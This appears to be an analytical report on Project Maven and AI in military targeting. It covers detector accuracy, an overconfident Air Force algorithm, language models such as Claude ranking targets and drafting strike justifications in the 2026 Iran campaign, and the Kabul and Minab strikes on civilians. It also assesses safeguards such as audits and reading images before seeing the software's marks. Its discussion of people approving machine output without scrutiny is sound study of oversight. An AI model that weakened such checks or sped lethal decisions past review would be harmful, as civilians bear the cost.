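The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone does not give a human figure for those conditions, so the gap could be wider or narrower.

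Livingstone describes the task only as identifying objects, so the 60 percent could be Maven's recall, its precision or its success at naming objects that someone had already located. It is also unclear whether the people and the software saw the same images.

If both figures are recall, an analyst who looked only at Maven's marks could find at most 60 percent of targets, compared with 84 percent if they read every image unaided. If they read every image and also used the marks, and their errors were independent of Maven's, they would find about 94 percent.

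Reviewing more imagery might not make up for lower recall. If analysts covered 40 percent more imagery but found 60 percent of the targets in it instead of 84 percent, they would find as many targets as before, assuming targets were equally common in the extra images (1.4 × 60 = 84).

However, without automated detection, analysts would realistically never look at many of the images. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. A detector that finds 60 percent of the targets in images no analyst would have opened is a large improvement, provided that it doesn't produce more false alarms than analysts can handle.

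These figures are at least two years old, and developers have kept retraining the models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency lists improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance among the objectives that Maven has helped military commands with. It gives no numbers and does not say clearly whether the models have reached that level. A newer public comparison is hard to find.

Other accounts support the finding that the algorithms perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. Soldiers told Probasco that the algorithms had got worse when the weather changed, and that developers had then improved them. Manson explains in an interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*) that the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. Technology companies retrained them overnight, using images that included the long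 column of tanks heading for Kyiv.

The 18th Airborne Corps was later able to pass Ukraine as many as 267 "points of interest" in a day with Maven's help. Kraus does not report how many turned out to be real targets.

Small and mobile targets remain difficult. Whitworth said in late 2024 that NGA looks for objects covering about two hundred-thousandths of a percent of the field of view, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise. In a scene ten kilometres square, that would be 20 square metres, roughly the footprint of a lorry. He replied that "mobiles are still that hard" when asked about mobile launchers disguised as civilian vehicles.

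### The Air Force's overconfident algorithm

In 2021 a US Air Force general described a trial in which an algorithm's confidence was badly misleading. The program was experimental, and Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* does not connect it with Maven. The algorithm performed well when developers gave it data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

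Its accuracy was now about 25 percent, but its confidence was about 90 percent. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. Mary "Missy" Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls this kind of failure brittleness. It occurs when most of the training images come from one viewpoint, and it is hard to avoid with missiles because few pictures show them from other angles.

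Raising the threshold would have removed few of the wrong detections if they also scored around 0.9. An analyst who saw only the scores would have had no warning that anything had changed.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear from the trial which change made the detector perform worse. Simpson also gave no sample size and did not define accuracy. His account is an example of how domain shift can ruin a detector's calibration, but it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

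### The 2026 Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase on what was possible before the software existed. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

These totals measure how many places American forces struck, not how many they identified correctly. A strike on the wrong building, like the one that hit a school in Minab, would count the same as a strike on a missile launcher.

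It is also unclear how much computer vision contributed. Commanders can choose fixed sites such as bases long before a war, using analysis that may not involve a detector. A detector would matter more for targets that move or that nobody had identified in advance. Manson expected many of the targets in Iran to be moving, but the military has not published a breakdown.

Livingstone points out that Iran's fixed installations are much less concealed than targets in Ukraine, so Iran may have been a relatively easy test in that respect. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets in Ukraine because they are all camouflaged. Good results against fixed installations in Iran would therefore not show that the same models can find launchers under netting.

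The Maven Smart System uses both computer vision and large language models, but news reports often credit the pace of the campaign to AI in general. The language models work mainly with text, and the one in use at the start of the war was Anthropic's Claude. According to Manson, the language models were speeding up decisions about targets, not finding them through computer vision. Livingstone reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also describes Central Command's use of Claude through the software.

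Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. Any such pattern depends on the detections being right. If two of six objects detected as launchers are fuel lorries, a written summary could report a battery of six, and an officer who read only the summary would not see the shapes in the imagery that might have raised doubts.

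GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures seem to measure capacity, since the average number of strikes in Iran was far lower, and they are not evidence of better detection. If staff numbers and working hours stayed the same, five times as many targets would leave people a fifth of the time to check each one.

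The Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products after a contract dispute with Anthropic. When CSIS published its guide, it was unclear which language models would replace Claude in the Maven Smart System. Replacing Claude would not by itself affect the system's computer vision models.

Several people have warned that human checking is falling behind. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed but the people using them may be unable to keep up. Critics raised the same concern at a September hearing in Washington, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The concern is plausible, but there are no public figures on how long analysts spent on each target or how many detections they rejected.

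Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. That goal would favour a low detection threshold, which would give analysts more false positives to reject.

### Why the error rates remain unknown

No one has published a false-negative rate for Maven in use, and it would be hard to measure in a war. People may later learn that a strike hit the wrong building, but a launcher that the software missed leaves no record unless it fires or someone finds it by other means. Testers could ask analysts to search a random sample of the images the software left unmarked, but if targets are rare, the analysts might have to search tens of thousands of images to find a single miss.

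Recall is easier to measure in exercises, because the organisers know where they put the practice targets. Testers and evaluators already take part in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, so the military may well have measured Maven's recall there. It would have a reasonable motive to keep the result secret, since a published miss rate would help opponents judge how well their concealment works. Practice targets might, however, be easier to find than real ones.

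The public claims about Maven compare one year with another, or an exercise with a war two decades earlier. New satellites, faster computers and more experienced staff could account for some of the improvement. To measure Maven's benefit to analysts, an agency would need to give the same images to similar groups, one with Maven and one without, and compare their errors as well as their speed.

Most of the favourable figures come from organisations with a stake in the system. NGA runs part of Maven and asks Congress for AI funding, and Palantir sells the software. CSIS is more independent, but it relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents. It states that the software can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no error rates from before and after the software was introduced.

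People with a stake in Maven can still be right about it. Kraus describes the official who took over NGA in 2022 (Whitworth) as a pointed sceptic of Maven who changed his mind within a few years. Manson's reporting includes failures as well as successes, though Kraus wonders whether some of her sources gave her a curated view. Other reporters have little chance to check these accounts, because Maven's budget is classified and the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

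False positives may also become harder to count. In February 2026, the month the war began, the Pentagon cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to a Politico report that Livingstone cites.

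## Two mistaken strikes: Kabul 2021 and Minab 2026

The public learns most about targeting errors that kill civilians and are then investigated. In Kabul in 2021, Americans watched a car on live video for hours and misunderstood what they saw. In Minab in 2026, a target database still listed a school as part of a naval base, about a decade after a fence had separated the two.

### The car in Kabul

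On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. A suicide bomber had attacked the city's airport three days earlier, and US forces expected another attack. Officials said the strike had destroyed a vehicle carrying bombs, but a New York Times investigation found that it had killed ten members of one family. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that seven of the dead were children.

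The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. US forces had intelligence that an attacker might use a white Corolla, and they followed his car by drone for about eight hours. They saw him make several stops, pick up passengers and load containers, and mistook this for preparations for an attack. Reporters later found that he had been driving colleagues around and that the containers held water.

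In November 2021 the US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed the Kabul strike on execution errors combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law. He also said that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch but was easy to miss in real time.

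White Corollas are very common in Kabul, so the car was weak evidence. An invented example shows how confirmation bias could make weak evidence seem strong. Suppose one white Corolla in a thousand belongs to a bomber, and watchers see the driver do five slightly suspicious things. If a bomber is 1.2 times as likely as anyone else to do each of them, the probability that the driver is a bomber rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.25 percent. If the watchers already suspect the driver and treat each act as five times as likely for a bomber, they will estimate the probability at about 76 percent.

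Watching for longer makes this error worse. After ten such acts, the watchers would be almost certain, but the correct probability would still be only 0.6 percent.

Better object detection would probably not have corrected the mistake. A detector could have labelled the car, passengers and containers correctly without changing the interpretation. It might have helped with the child, if it had marked a small figure near the car and somebody had noticed in time to stop the launch.

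### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building in Minab, a town in southern Iran, once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays reporting by CNN.

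The New York Times (2026) found other changes in satellite images. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls decorated in blue and pink. The newspaper could not establish exactly when the school opened.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts then reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

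It is unclear what those reviews involved. A reviewer who checked only whether the building was still standing would have confirmed the entry. Finding out what the building was now used for would have required newer images or other sources.

Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake either. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to around 2019, about three years after the fence was in place and near the time the analyst noticed the school. If so, anyone who examined it closely could have seen that the building no longer belonged to the base.

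The database, known as MIDB, made corrections slow. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in information. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The Decoder also reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

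Updating the information on Minab was probably not a high priority. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times. Iran's navy became a top priority only with the war.

Several people should still have caught the error. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against images or data from NGA, and US Central Command officers are responsible for verifying what they receive. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a legal review based on the same old label would not have exposed the problem. The reviews would then all have shared one error, much as an analyst and a detector can both miss the same hidden launcher.

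Target vetting, an optional further check, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether anyone at Central Command requested vetting.

The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that information on possible targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the warnings were part of the software used to develop targets.

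These warnings concerned the age of the information, and nobody has reported that any of them identified the building as a school. The number of entries with warnings is not public. If hundreds had the same warning, commanders would have had good reason to check them all, but they could not have told from the warning which entry was wrong.

Sources disagree about what the planners thought they were hitting. The DIA's data labelled the building as a military target within the naval base, but The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials had believed it was an arms depot. One person familiar with the strike told the newspaper there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

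### The strike and the death toll

Tomahawk missiles, which only the United States fired in this war, hit the school on the morning of 28 February 2026, while classes were in session. Just Security says three missiles struck the compound in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, and the second hit that room. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) says two missiles hit the school.

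A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This makes a stray missile unlikely and fits the account in which the label was wrong and the missile hit the building planners had chosen.

There is no agreed death toll. The most detailed count, from the prosecutor in Minab, lists 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) also reports a count by independent investigators.

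| Whose figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Independent investigators, reported by Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, as reported by AP | 168 | Most |
| Iranian officials in March, as reported by The New York Times | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as reported by Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The last row adds Cohen's figures of 168 children and 14 adults. Since AP gives 168 as the total, either Cohen or AP may have misread the state media's number. Many early accounts called the school a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

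The UN mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's total. Older, higher figures were still circulating in July, when a letter from Democratic senators gave at least 175 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### An inquiry without a published report

By early July the Pentagon had completed only two of the three stages that normally make up a battle damage assessment. The first two check matters such as whether the missile hit its intended target and what damage it did. They were finished within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts normally examine all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened, but nobody had ordered this stage, Cohen's sources said.

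A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command then took longer because the failures went back years. Cohen's other sources said the two reviews could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not easily learn from the mistake.

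Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active missile base, according to Sky News' *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026). The satellite images show a fence between the school and the neighbouring naval base. Shalev says Cooper also acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump at first blamed Iran and later said it might never be possible to tell what had happened.

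According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the investigation had been almost finished for months and that officials would not publish the report before the midterm elections on 3 November. It reportedly blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and over-reliance on AI. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor described the state of the inquiry.

The UN mission went further, according to Crust News. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the findings. Just Security had argued that a war crimes case would be difficult if the strike was an honest mistake, and that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible without evidence that they had received a specific warning. The reported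 warnings about old data weaken that argument, but they were about a whole set of records and so were less specific than a warning about the school.

### What part AI played

People began to suspect AI within days. The public had recently learned that the US military was using Claude, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary to ask how far the military had relied on AI in Iran. The New York Times then reported on 11 March that investigators had looked at AI models and other software, but that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and a common kind of human error was more likely.

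A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was a fixed site, probably on a list that American analysts had compiled over decades.

The dates support them. The label was created while the building belonged to the base, which it had stopped doing by 2016. Project Maven began only in 2017, so a Maven detector almost certainly did not create the label. Claude did not create it either. Accounts differ on what Claude did on the first day. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets, while The New York Times says it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

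Software could still have contributed after the label existed, for example by ranking the building highly enough for a first-day strike or by copying the old label into a new summary without its date. An analysis in Just Security suggests that if a tool such as the Maven Smart System took in old target codes without checking them, it may have given them "a false aura of analytical confidence". No published evidence shows that this happened.

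Software could also have contributed by speeding up the campaign, even if it processed every record correctly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI could have worsened the effects of the faulty intelligence without having created it, because AI changes the conditions in which people exercise judgement. With more targets to approve, planners may have had less time to ask why a walled-off building with a sports field was on the list.

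The October account of "over-reliance on AI" seems to contradict what officials said in March. Both can be true if the officials meant that AI did not create the error and the investigators meant that people trusted AI to catch it. The later account should be better informed, since the March statements were preliminary. But it reached the public through unnamed officials, and neither Crust News nor O'Connor says which system people relied on or what they expected it to do.

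If reviewers accepted the label because it appeared in an official system, they made the same kind of mistake as someone who accepts a detector's false box. A reviewer who never opened a current image would fit the weak form of automation bias, in which people do not look at contrary evidence. Commanders who saw a warning and went ahead look more like the strong form. But if they went ahead to save time, as Cohen's sources say, they may not have trusted the data much.

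This sort of error can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

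### Whether change detection would have prevented Minab

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Software could have detected some of the changes. A sports field is large enough to show up clearly in ordinary commercial satellite images. A fence is thin but casts a shadow, and a new gate usually comes with a path. The blue and pink walls would be hard to see from directly overhead.

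Whether the software flagged anything would have depended on which images it compared. Comparing an image from 2013 with one from 2026 should have revealed the fence and the new entrances, but comparing one from 2019 with one from 2026 might have revealed almost nothing, because the building was already a school by 2019. A system that replaces its baseline with each new image would have flagged the fence only once, around 2015. If nobody had acted on that flag, every later comparison would have looked normal.

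The software would therefore need to compare the current image with one from when somebody last established what the building was for. The database would have to record the date of that judgement separately from the date of the latest review. At Minab, a review that merely confirmed the old entry could have made the label look recent.

Albergotti's sources said that people review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for a computer vision comparison if they notice something odd. But a reviewer who has not compared old and new images has little reason to find anything odd about a building next to a naval base. Running the comparison on every target would avoid this problem, though it would produce many flags.

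Suppose, using invented numbers, that a target list contains 2,000 fixed sites and 10 of them have become civilian since the last proper check. The software flags nine of the 10, but it also flags 30 percent of the others, because fences and sheds also go up on military bases. Analysts would get 606 flags, of which only 1.5 percent would be sites that had become civilian. At half an hour each, the flags would take about 300 hours to check, or about four working days for ten analysts. That is too slow for a review the day before a strike, but there is ample time to do it for a list that has existed for years.

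A flag for a new fence would also not identify the building as a school, because armies build fences inside their own bases. Public information would have been more useful. The school had been online for years, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

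Such a check would probably have raised doubts about the Minab strike, but it would be less reliable elsewhere. Many small schools and clinics may have no listing, and an army could invent listings for its barracks, so someone would still have to decide whether to believe a listing.

The strongest objection to Albergotti's claim is that the analyst recorded the changes at Minab in 2019. A source also told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had detected them, but that the findings never reached the target database. The two accounts may describe the same event, because the analyst also used a digital tool. Either way, American intelligence already had the information that change detection would have supplied.

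Another flag could also have failed to prevent the strike. Suppose, again using invented figures, that software has a 95 percent chance of noticing the conversion, the finding has a 30 percent chance of reaching the target database, and commanders then have a 50 percent chance of acting on it. Multiplying these gives about a 14 percent chance of preventing the strike. Perfect detection would raise that only to 15 percent, but getting 90 percent of findings into the database would raise it to 43 percent.

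Even a connected system might have failed at the last step, since commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had. A "possible school" warning would be harder to ignore than a warning that a record is old, but a hurried officer might still dismiss it if it were one of 606 flags and the previous 50 had been sheds.

Automated change detection could therefore have given analysts another chance to correct the entry, especially if it had run years before the war. But the evidence does not show that it would have prevented the strike, because most of the failures reported in the press came after somebody had noticed the change.

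### Mistakes that nobody investigates

The Kabul and Minab strikes are well known because of who died and because outsiders could check the official account. Officials presented the Kabul strike as a success until reporters found the family. If the missile had hit an empty car, officials might still count it as a car bomb destroyed. They can also record a hit on a disused warehouse in Iran as a hit on a weapons depot, and outsiders have little reason to investigate.

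Like the Cuba and Iraq cases, these cases therefore can't give an error rate. The Iran campaign had 13,000 targets in its first 38 days, so one mistake would be less than 0.01 percent, and 130 would be 1 percent. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that the White House claimed all the targets were legitimate, but that news media documented the destruction of civilian facilities. The UN mission also blamed the United States for the strike in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out.

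Prevented errors are even harder to count. An analyst may have removed another school from the target list in January, perhaps because software flagged a new playground, and no strike or inquiry would have followed. Without a count of such cases, nobody can tell whether automated checks catch most errors of this kind or almost none. The same is true of human reviewers, because their failures at Minab are public but records of the errors they caught are presumably classified.

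Knowing the outcome also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. Anyone looking at the Minab images today knows the painted rectangle is a school sports field. A reviewer with hundreds of sites to check might have taken it for a drill ground. A fairer test would mix old images of Minab with images of real bases and give them to analysts who did not know the case. If most picked out the school within a minute or two, the failure was mainly that nobody looked. If few did, requiring another look would have helped less than critics assume.

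The sources also have their own interests. Most of the people who spoke about Minab were anonymous, and several organisations had reasons to blame others. Central Command could point to the DIA's data, while the DIA could point to Central Command's duty to check it. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, may also have a stake. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He has also warned about relying too much on machines, so his remarks are not simply a defence of the technology.

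Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error if it merely copied existing military tasks. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results, because a military that does not assess its operations cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

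## Proposals for dividing the work, and the evidence for them

Most people who write about automation in geospatial intelligence think machines should find objects and people should decide what the objects mean. They disagree about how much imagery people should still scan themselves, and about whether people will check the machine's output properly.

### Machine-first detection

Pierson wants software to make the first pass over imagery by default. Analysts would scan by hand only when necessary, and would have to justify doing so.

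The main argument for automated analysis is the volume of imagery. According to Pierson, sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the whole American system processed in a year during the Cold War. Even a mediocre detector is an improvement when the imagery would otherwise go unsearched. Pierson also points to China, which uses automated tracking and change detection across the South China Sea. She argues that China's advantage there comes from continuous coverage and earlier warning, and doesn't depend on classifying every ship correctly.

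Pierson thinks institutions are holding the United States back more than technology is. Agencies make analysts personally responsible for their judgements, so analysts have good reason to check everything by hand. Agencies also expect AI to be accurate, explainable and hard to deceive at once, which is more than they ask of people. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, also complained that the Pentagon had sometimes seemed to hold machines to a higher standard than people. He was speaking during the Iran war in a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*.

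The case for machine-first detection is weaker for images that analysts already read. Pierson calls the technology mature but does not compare the error rates of machine-first and manual work. In the US military's 2024 figures, which Tech Brew also reports, Maven was much less accurate than human analysts. If that gap still existed, switching to machine-first detection at a closely watched base would probably mean missing targets that analysts now find. Newer models may have closed the gap, but the recent public figures measure speed, not accuracy. Markham told Congress that NGA Maven had cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases.

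Adding a human check does not guarantee a good result either. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. In a very wide search, though, relying on analysts alone may not be possible even if they would do better, because no agency has enough of them to read every image.

The best default may therefore vary by location. A detector mostly marks the kinds of object in its training data, and cues for expected targets can draw attention away from unexpected ones. Manual scanning should be most useful for finding unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places, which Kalweit thought analysts had too little time to do. Automating the monitoring of familiar sites could give them that time.

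### Whether analysts would lose their skill

*Human-On-The-Loop*, a 2020 article by Arthur, Ayers and colleagues (three NGA employees and one from the research organisation MITRE), argues that analysts learn to notice faint signs by studying the same areas repeatedly, and that they will become less sensitive to those signs if they look at less imagery. The article quotes a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

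The article's evidence is an analogy. London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets, have more grey matter in the hippocampus (a part of the brain used in navigation) than bus drivers. Motorists who rely on navigation apps remember less of their routes. This suggests that practice matters, but it doesn't show how quickly an imagery analyst's skills would decline or whether a few hours of practice a week would prevent it.

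The Sandia radar study partly supports both sides. Experience clearly helped, but engineers who did not search radar images for a living were almost as accurate as the professional analysts. Daily scanning may therefore improve speed more than accuracy, although eight people in each group is too few to be sure.

A supporter of machine-first detection could also argue that counting the same trucks in the same vehicle park teaches an analyst very little. Arthur and colleagues would presumably reply that this is how analysts learn what normal looks like. An analyst who has seen the park on a hundred quiet days may notice fresh tyre tracks leading to a shed, which someone who opens the image only when the software flags it may miss.

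Machine-first detection also creates a training problem. Freedberg (2025) reports that Whitworth wanted experienced staff, some with more than 40 years' service, to act as "coaches and mentors" for the models. Those staff learned by reading images themselves, and their successors would need another way to learn. One option is regular practice on old images without the software. If the agency knew what was in the images, it could also check whether analysts' unaided accuracy was falling.

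Arthur and colleagues want machines to find objects while people supervise the system and keep studying the imagery in depth. They object to a design in which people "simply validate the results".

### Whether people would still check properly

Shanahan worries most about the pressure for more targets. In his experience, commanders start asking for more about two weeks into any war, and he fears that AI will increase the pressure until people approve what it finds without scrutiny. Steven Feldstein, on the same panel, estimated that a thousand strikes a day would leave about 70 seconds for each decision. One team handling them in turn around the clock would actually have 86 seconds for each, and several teams working at once would have longer.

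Pierson answers that machine-first detection moves people from triage to judgement, so they should have more time to think. Whether they do depends on how agencies use the hours they save. In the launcher example, the detector cuts the work from 102 hours to 38, or about 11 minutes a mark. An agency could spend all 102 hours on the same marks and give each one 29 minutes. If it ran five times as many searches in those hours instead, each mark would get less than six minutes. Shanahan said he used to argue that automation would give analysts and targeting staff time back, but is no longer sure.

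*READY or Not* notes that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the check. An agency could look for this by recording how long each check takes and how many marks each person rejects. A low rejection rate would not prove that reviewers were approving marks without checking them, since the marks might be correct, so someone would also have to re-examine a sample. Shanahan wants the military to compare people alone, machines alone and the two together after each campaign.

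### How little testing oversight has had

Researchers recommend human checking far more often than they test it. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* and found that evaluation by human analysts was largely absent. They still recommend that analysts verify the AI's output, as the most defensible arrangement for now. Their review mainly covers text and cyber investigations, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on oversight in general, most of which is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, like the letter searches at Sandia.

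Palmieri and colleagues also give an example of how much results depend on the test. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 91 percent on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72 percent. In a different test built around analysts' real workflow, no model produced acceptable work on the complex parts. Newer models may do better, but a safeguard could similarly do well in a simple test and fail in a realistic one.

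### Lower thresholds

The table shows how many more of the ten launchers analysts would find with a lower threshold and how much more time they would spend checking, assuming that the scores follow bell curves and that each check takes as long as it did for the methane analysts.

| Launchers marked, out of 10 | False marks | Hours to check all the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 | 7 |
| 9.5 | 200 | 38 |
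| 9.9 | 850 | 150 |

The option in the last row takes longer than reading every tile by eye. Compared with the middle row, it takes about 110 more hours and finds, on average, less than half a launcher more. It could still be worthwhile if missing a launcher would be disastrous, or if analysts could dismiss most false marks at a glance, as they did with the Chinese missile sites.

Lowering the threshold also does not prevent some misses, such as the waves that the models still failed to detect. Frequent false alarms can disrupt analysts who have other work to do.

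### Reading the image before seeing the marks

A second safeguard is to have an analyst read the image and record an answer before the software shows its boxes, so the boxes can't influence where the analyst looks.

The best evidence from imagery comes from the searches in Peru and China, where people who examined the images without the detector's marks found real sites that the detector or its users had missed. In Peru, they added more than a third to the detector's total. Neither study tested whether the same people would have found fewer sites with the marks on the screen.

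Evidence on that question comes mostly from other fields. In the breast-screening comparison, the final decisions caught fewer cancers when an AI had read the mammogram first than when a radiologist had. The comparison varied who read first, so it did not test whether a person should commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Mammograms are also much more uniform than satellite images, and radiologists look for a few kinds of abnormality that nobody is trying to hide. The result is a reason to worry about reading order in imagery work, but the size of the effect would probably be different there.

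*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment on "cognitive forcing", which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept its advice. This design reduced over-reliance, but people liked it less than an easier interface. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also found that people accepted wrong advice less often when they were made to put more effort into checking.

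An agency could have a person look at every image when monitoring a few important sites or making the final check on a target, but not when searching half a country.

### Auditing unmarked images

In a random audit, analysts read a sample of the images that the software left unmarked. Ideally, these are mixed with marked images, and all the boxes are hidden. This is the most direct way to learn what the detector misses. It would also help to estimate the base rate, which the wave-detection service could not estimate from its experts' reviews.

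A small audit can be falsely reassuring. If analysts read 1,000 unmarked tiles from the launcher search and find nothing, the true rate of missed launchers could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or about 29 in the 9,790 unmarked tiles. The expected number in those tiles is half a launcher, or one in about 20,000 tiles, so an agency would have to combine audits from many searches to measure a rate that low.

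Analysts would find more misses by sampling most heavily just below the threshold. If the scores follow bell curves, about four fifths of the missed launchers are among the 650 tiles with the next highest scores, or roughly one launcher per 1,600 tiles. The sample should still include some tiles with very low scores, because a launcher under good netting may score no higher than empty forest. Testers could also slip in old images of known launchers to measure the auditors' misses as well as the detector's.

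Public results from audits of this kind by imagery agencies are hard to find. Such audits would also give analysts regular practice in reading images without help.

Pierson also proposes that satellites run detectors on board and filter their images, so that they send less data to the ground. If a satellite discarded its unmarked images, nobody could audit them for misses or return to them later, as NGA did with its images of Al Musayyib after the Iraq war. Sending down a random sample of the unmarked images would allow audits, but nobody could return to the rest.

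### Showing the machine's confidence

Displaying a score with each mark should help analysts decide which marks to examine most carefully, and the experiments with graded highlighting support this. But the Air Force's overconfident algorithm shows that scores can mislead. They are useful only if they are calibrated for the conditions in which analysts use them.

Explaining the score may not help much. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from fields such as healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often don't make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who knew little about AI.

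An alternative is to show the detector's recent record, such as "5 of the last 100 marks in this region were real". Unlike a raw score, this would take account of the base rate. Analysts would need to report regularly which marks were right, and experiments would need to test whether showing the record improves their decisions.

### What a score means under ICD 203

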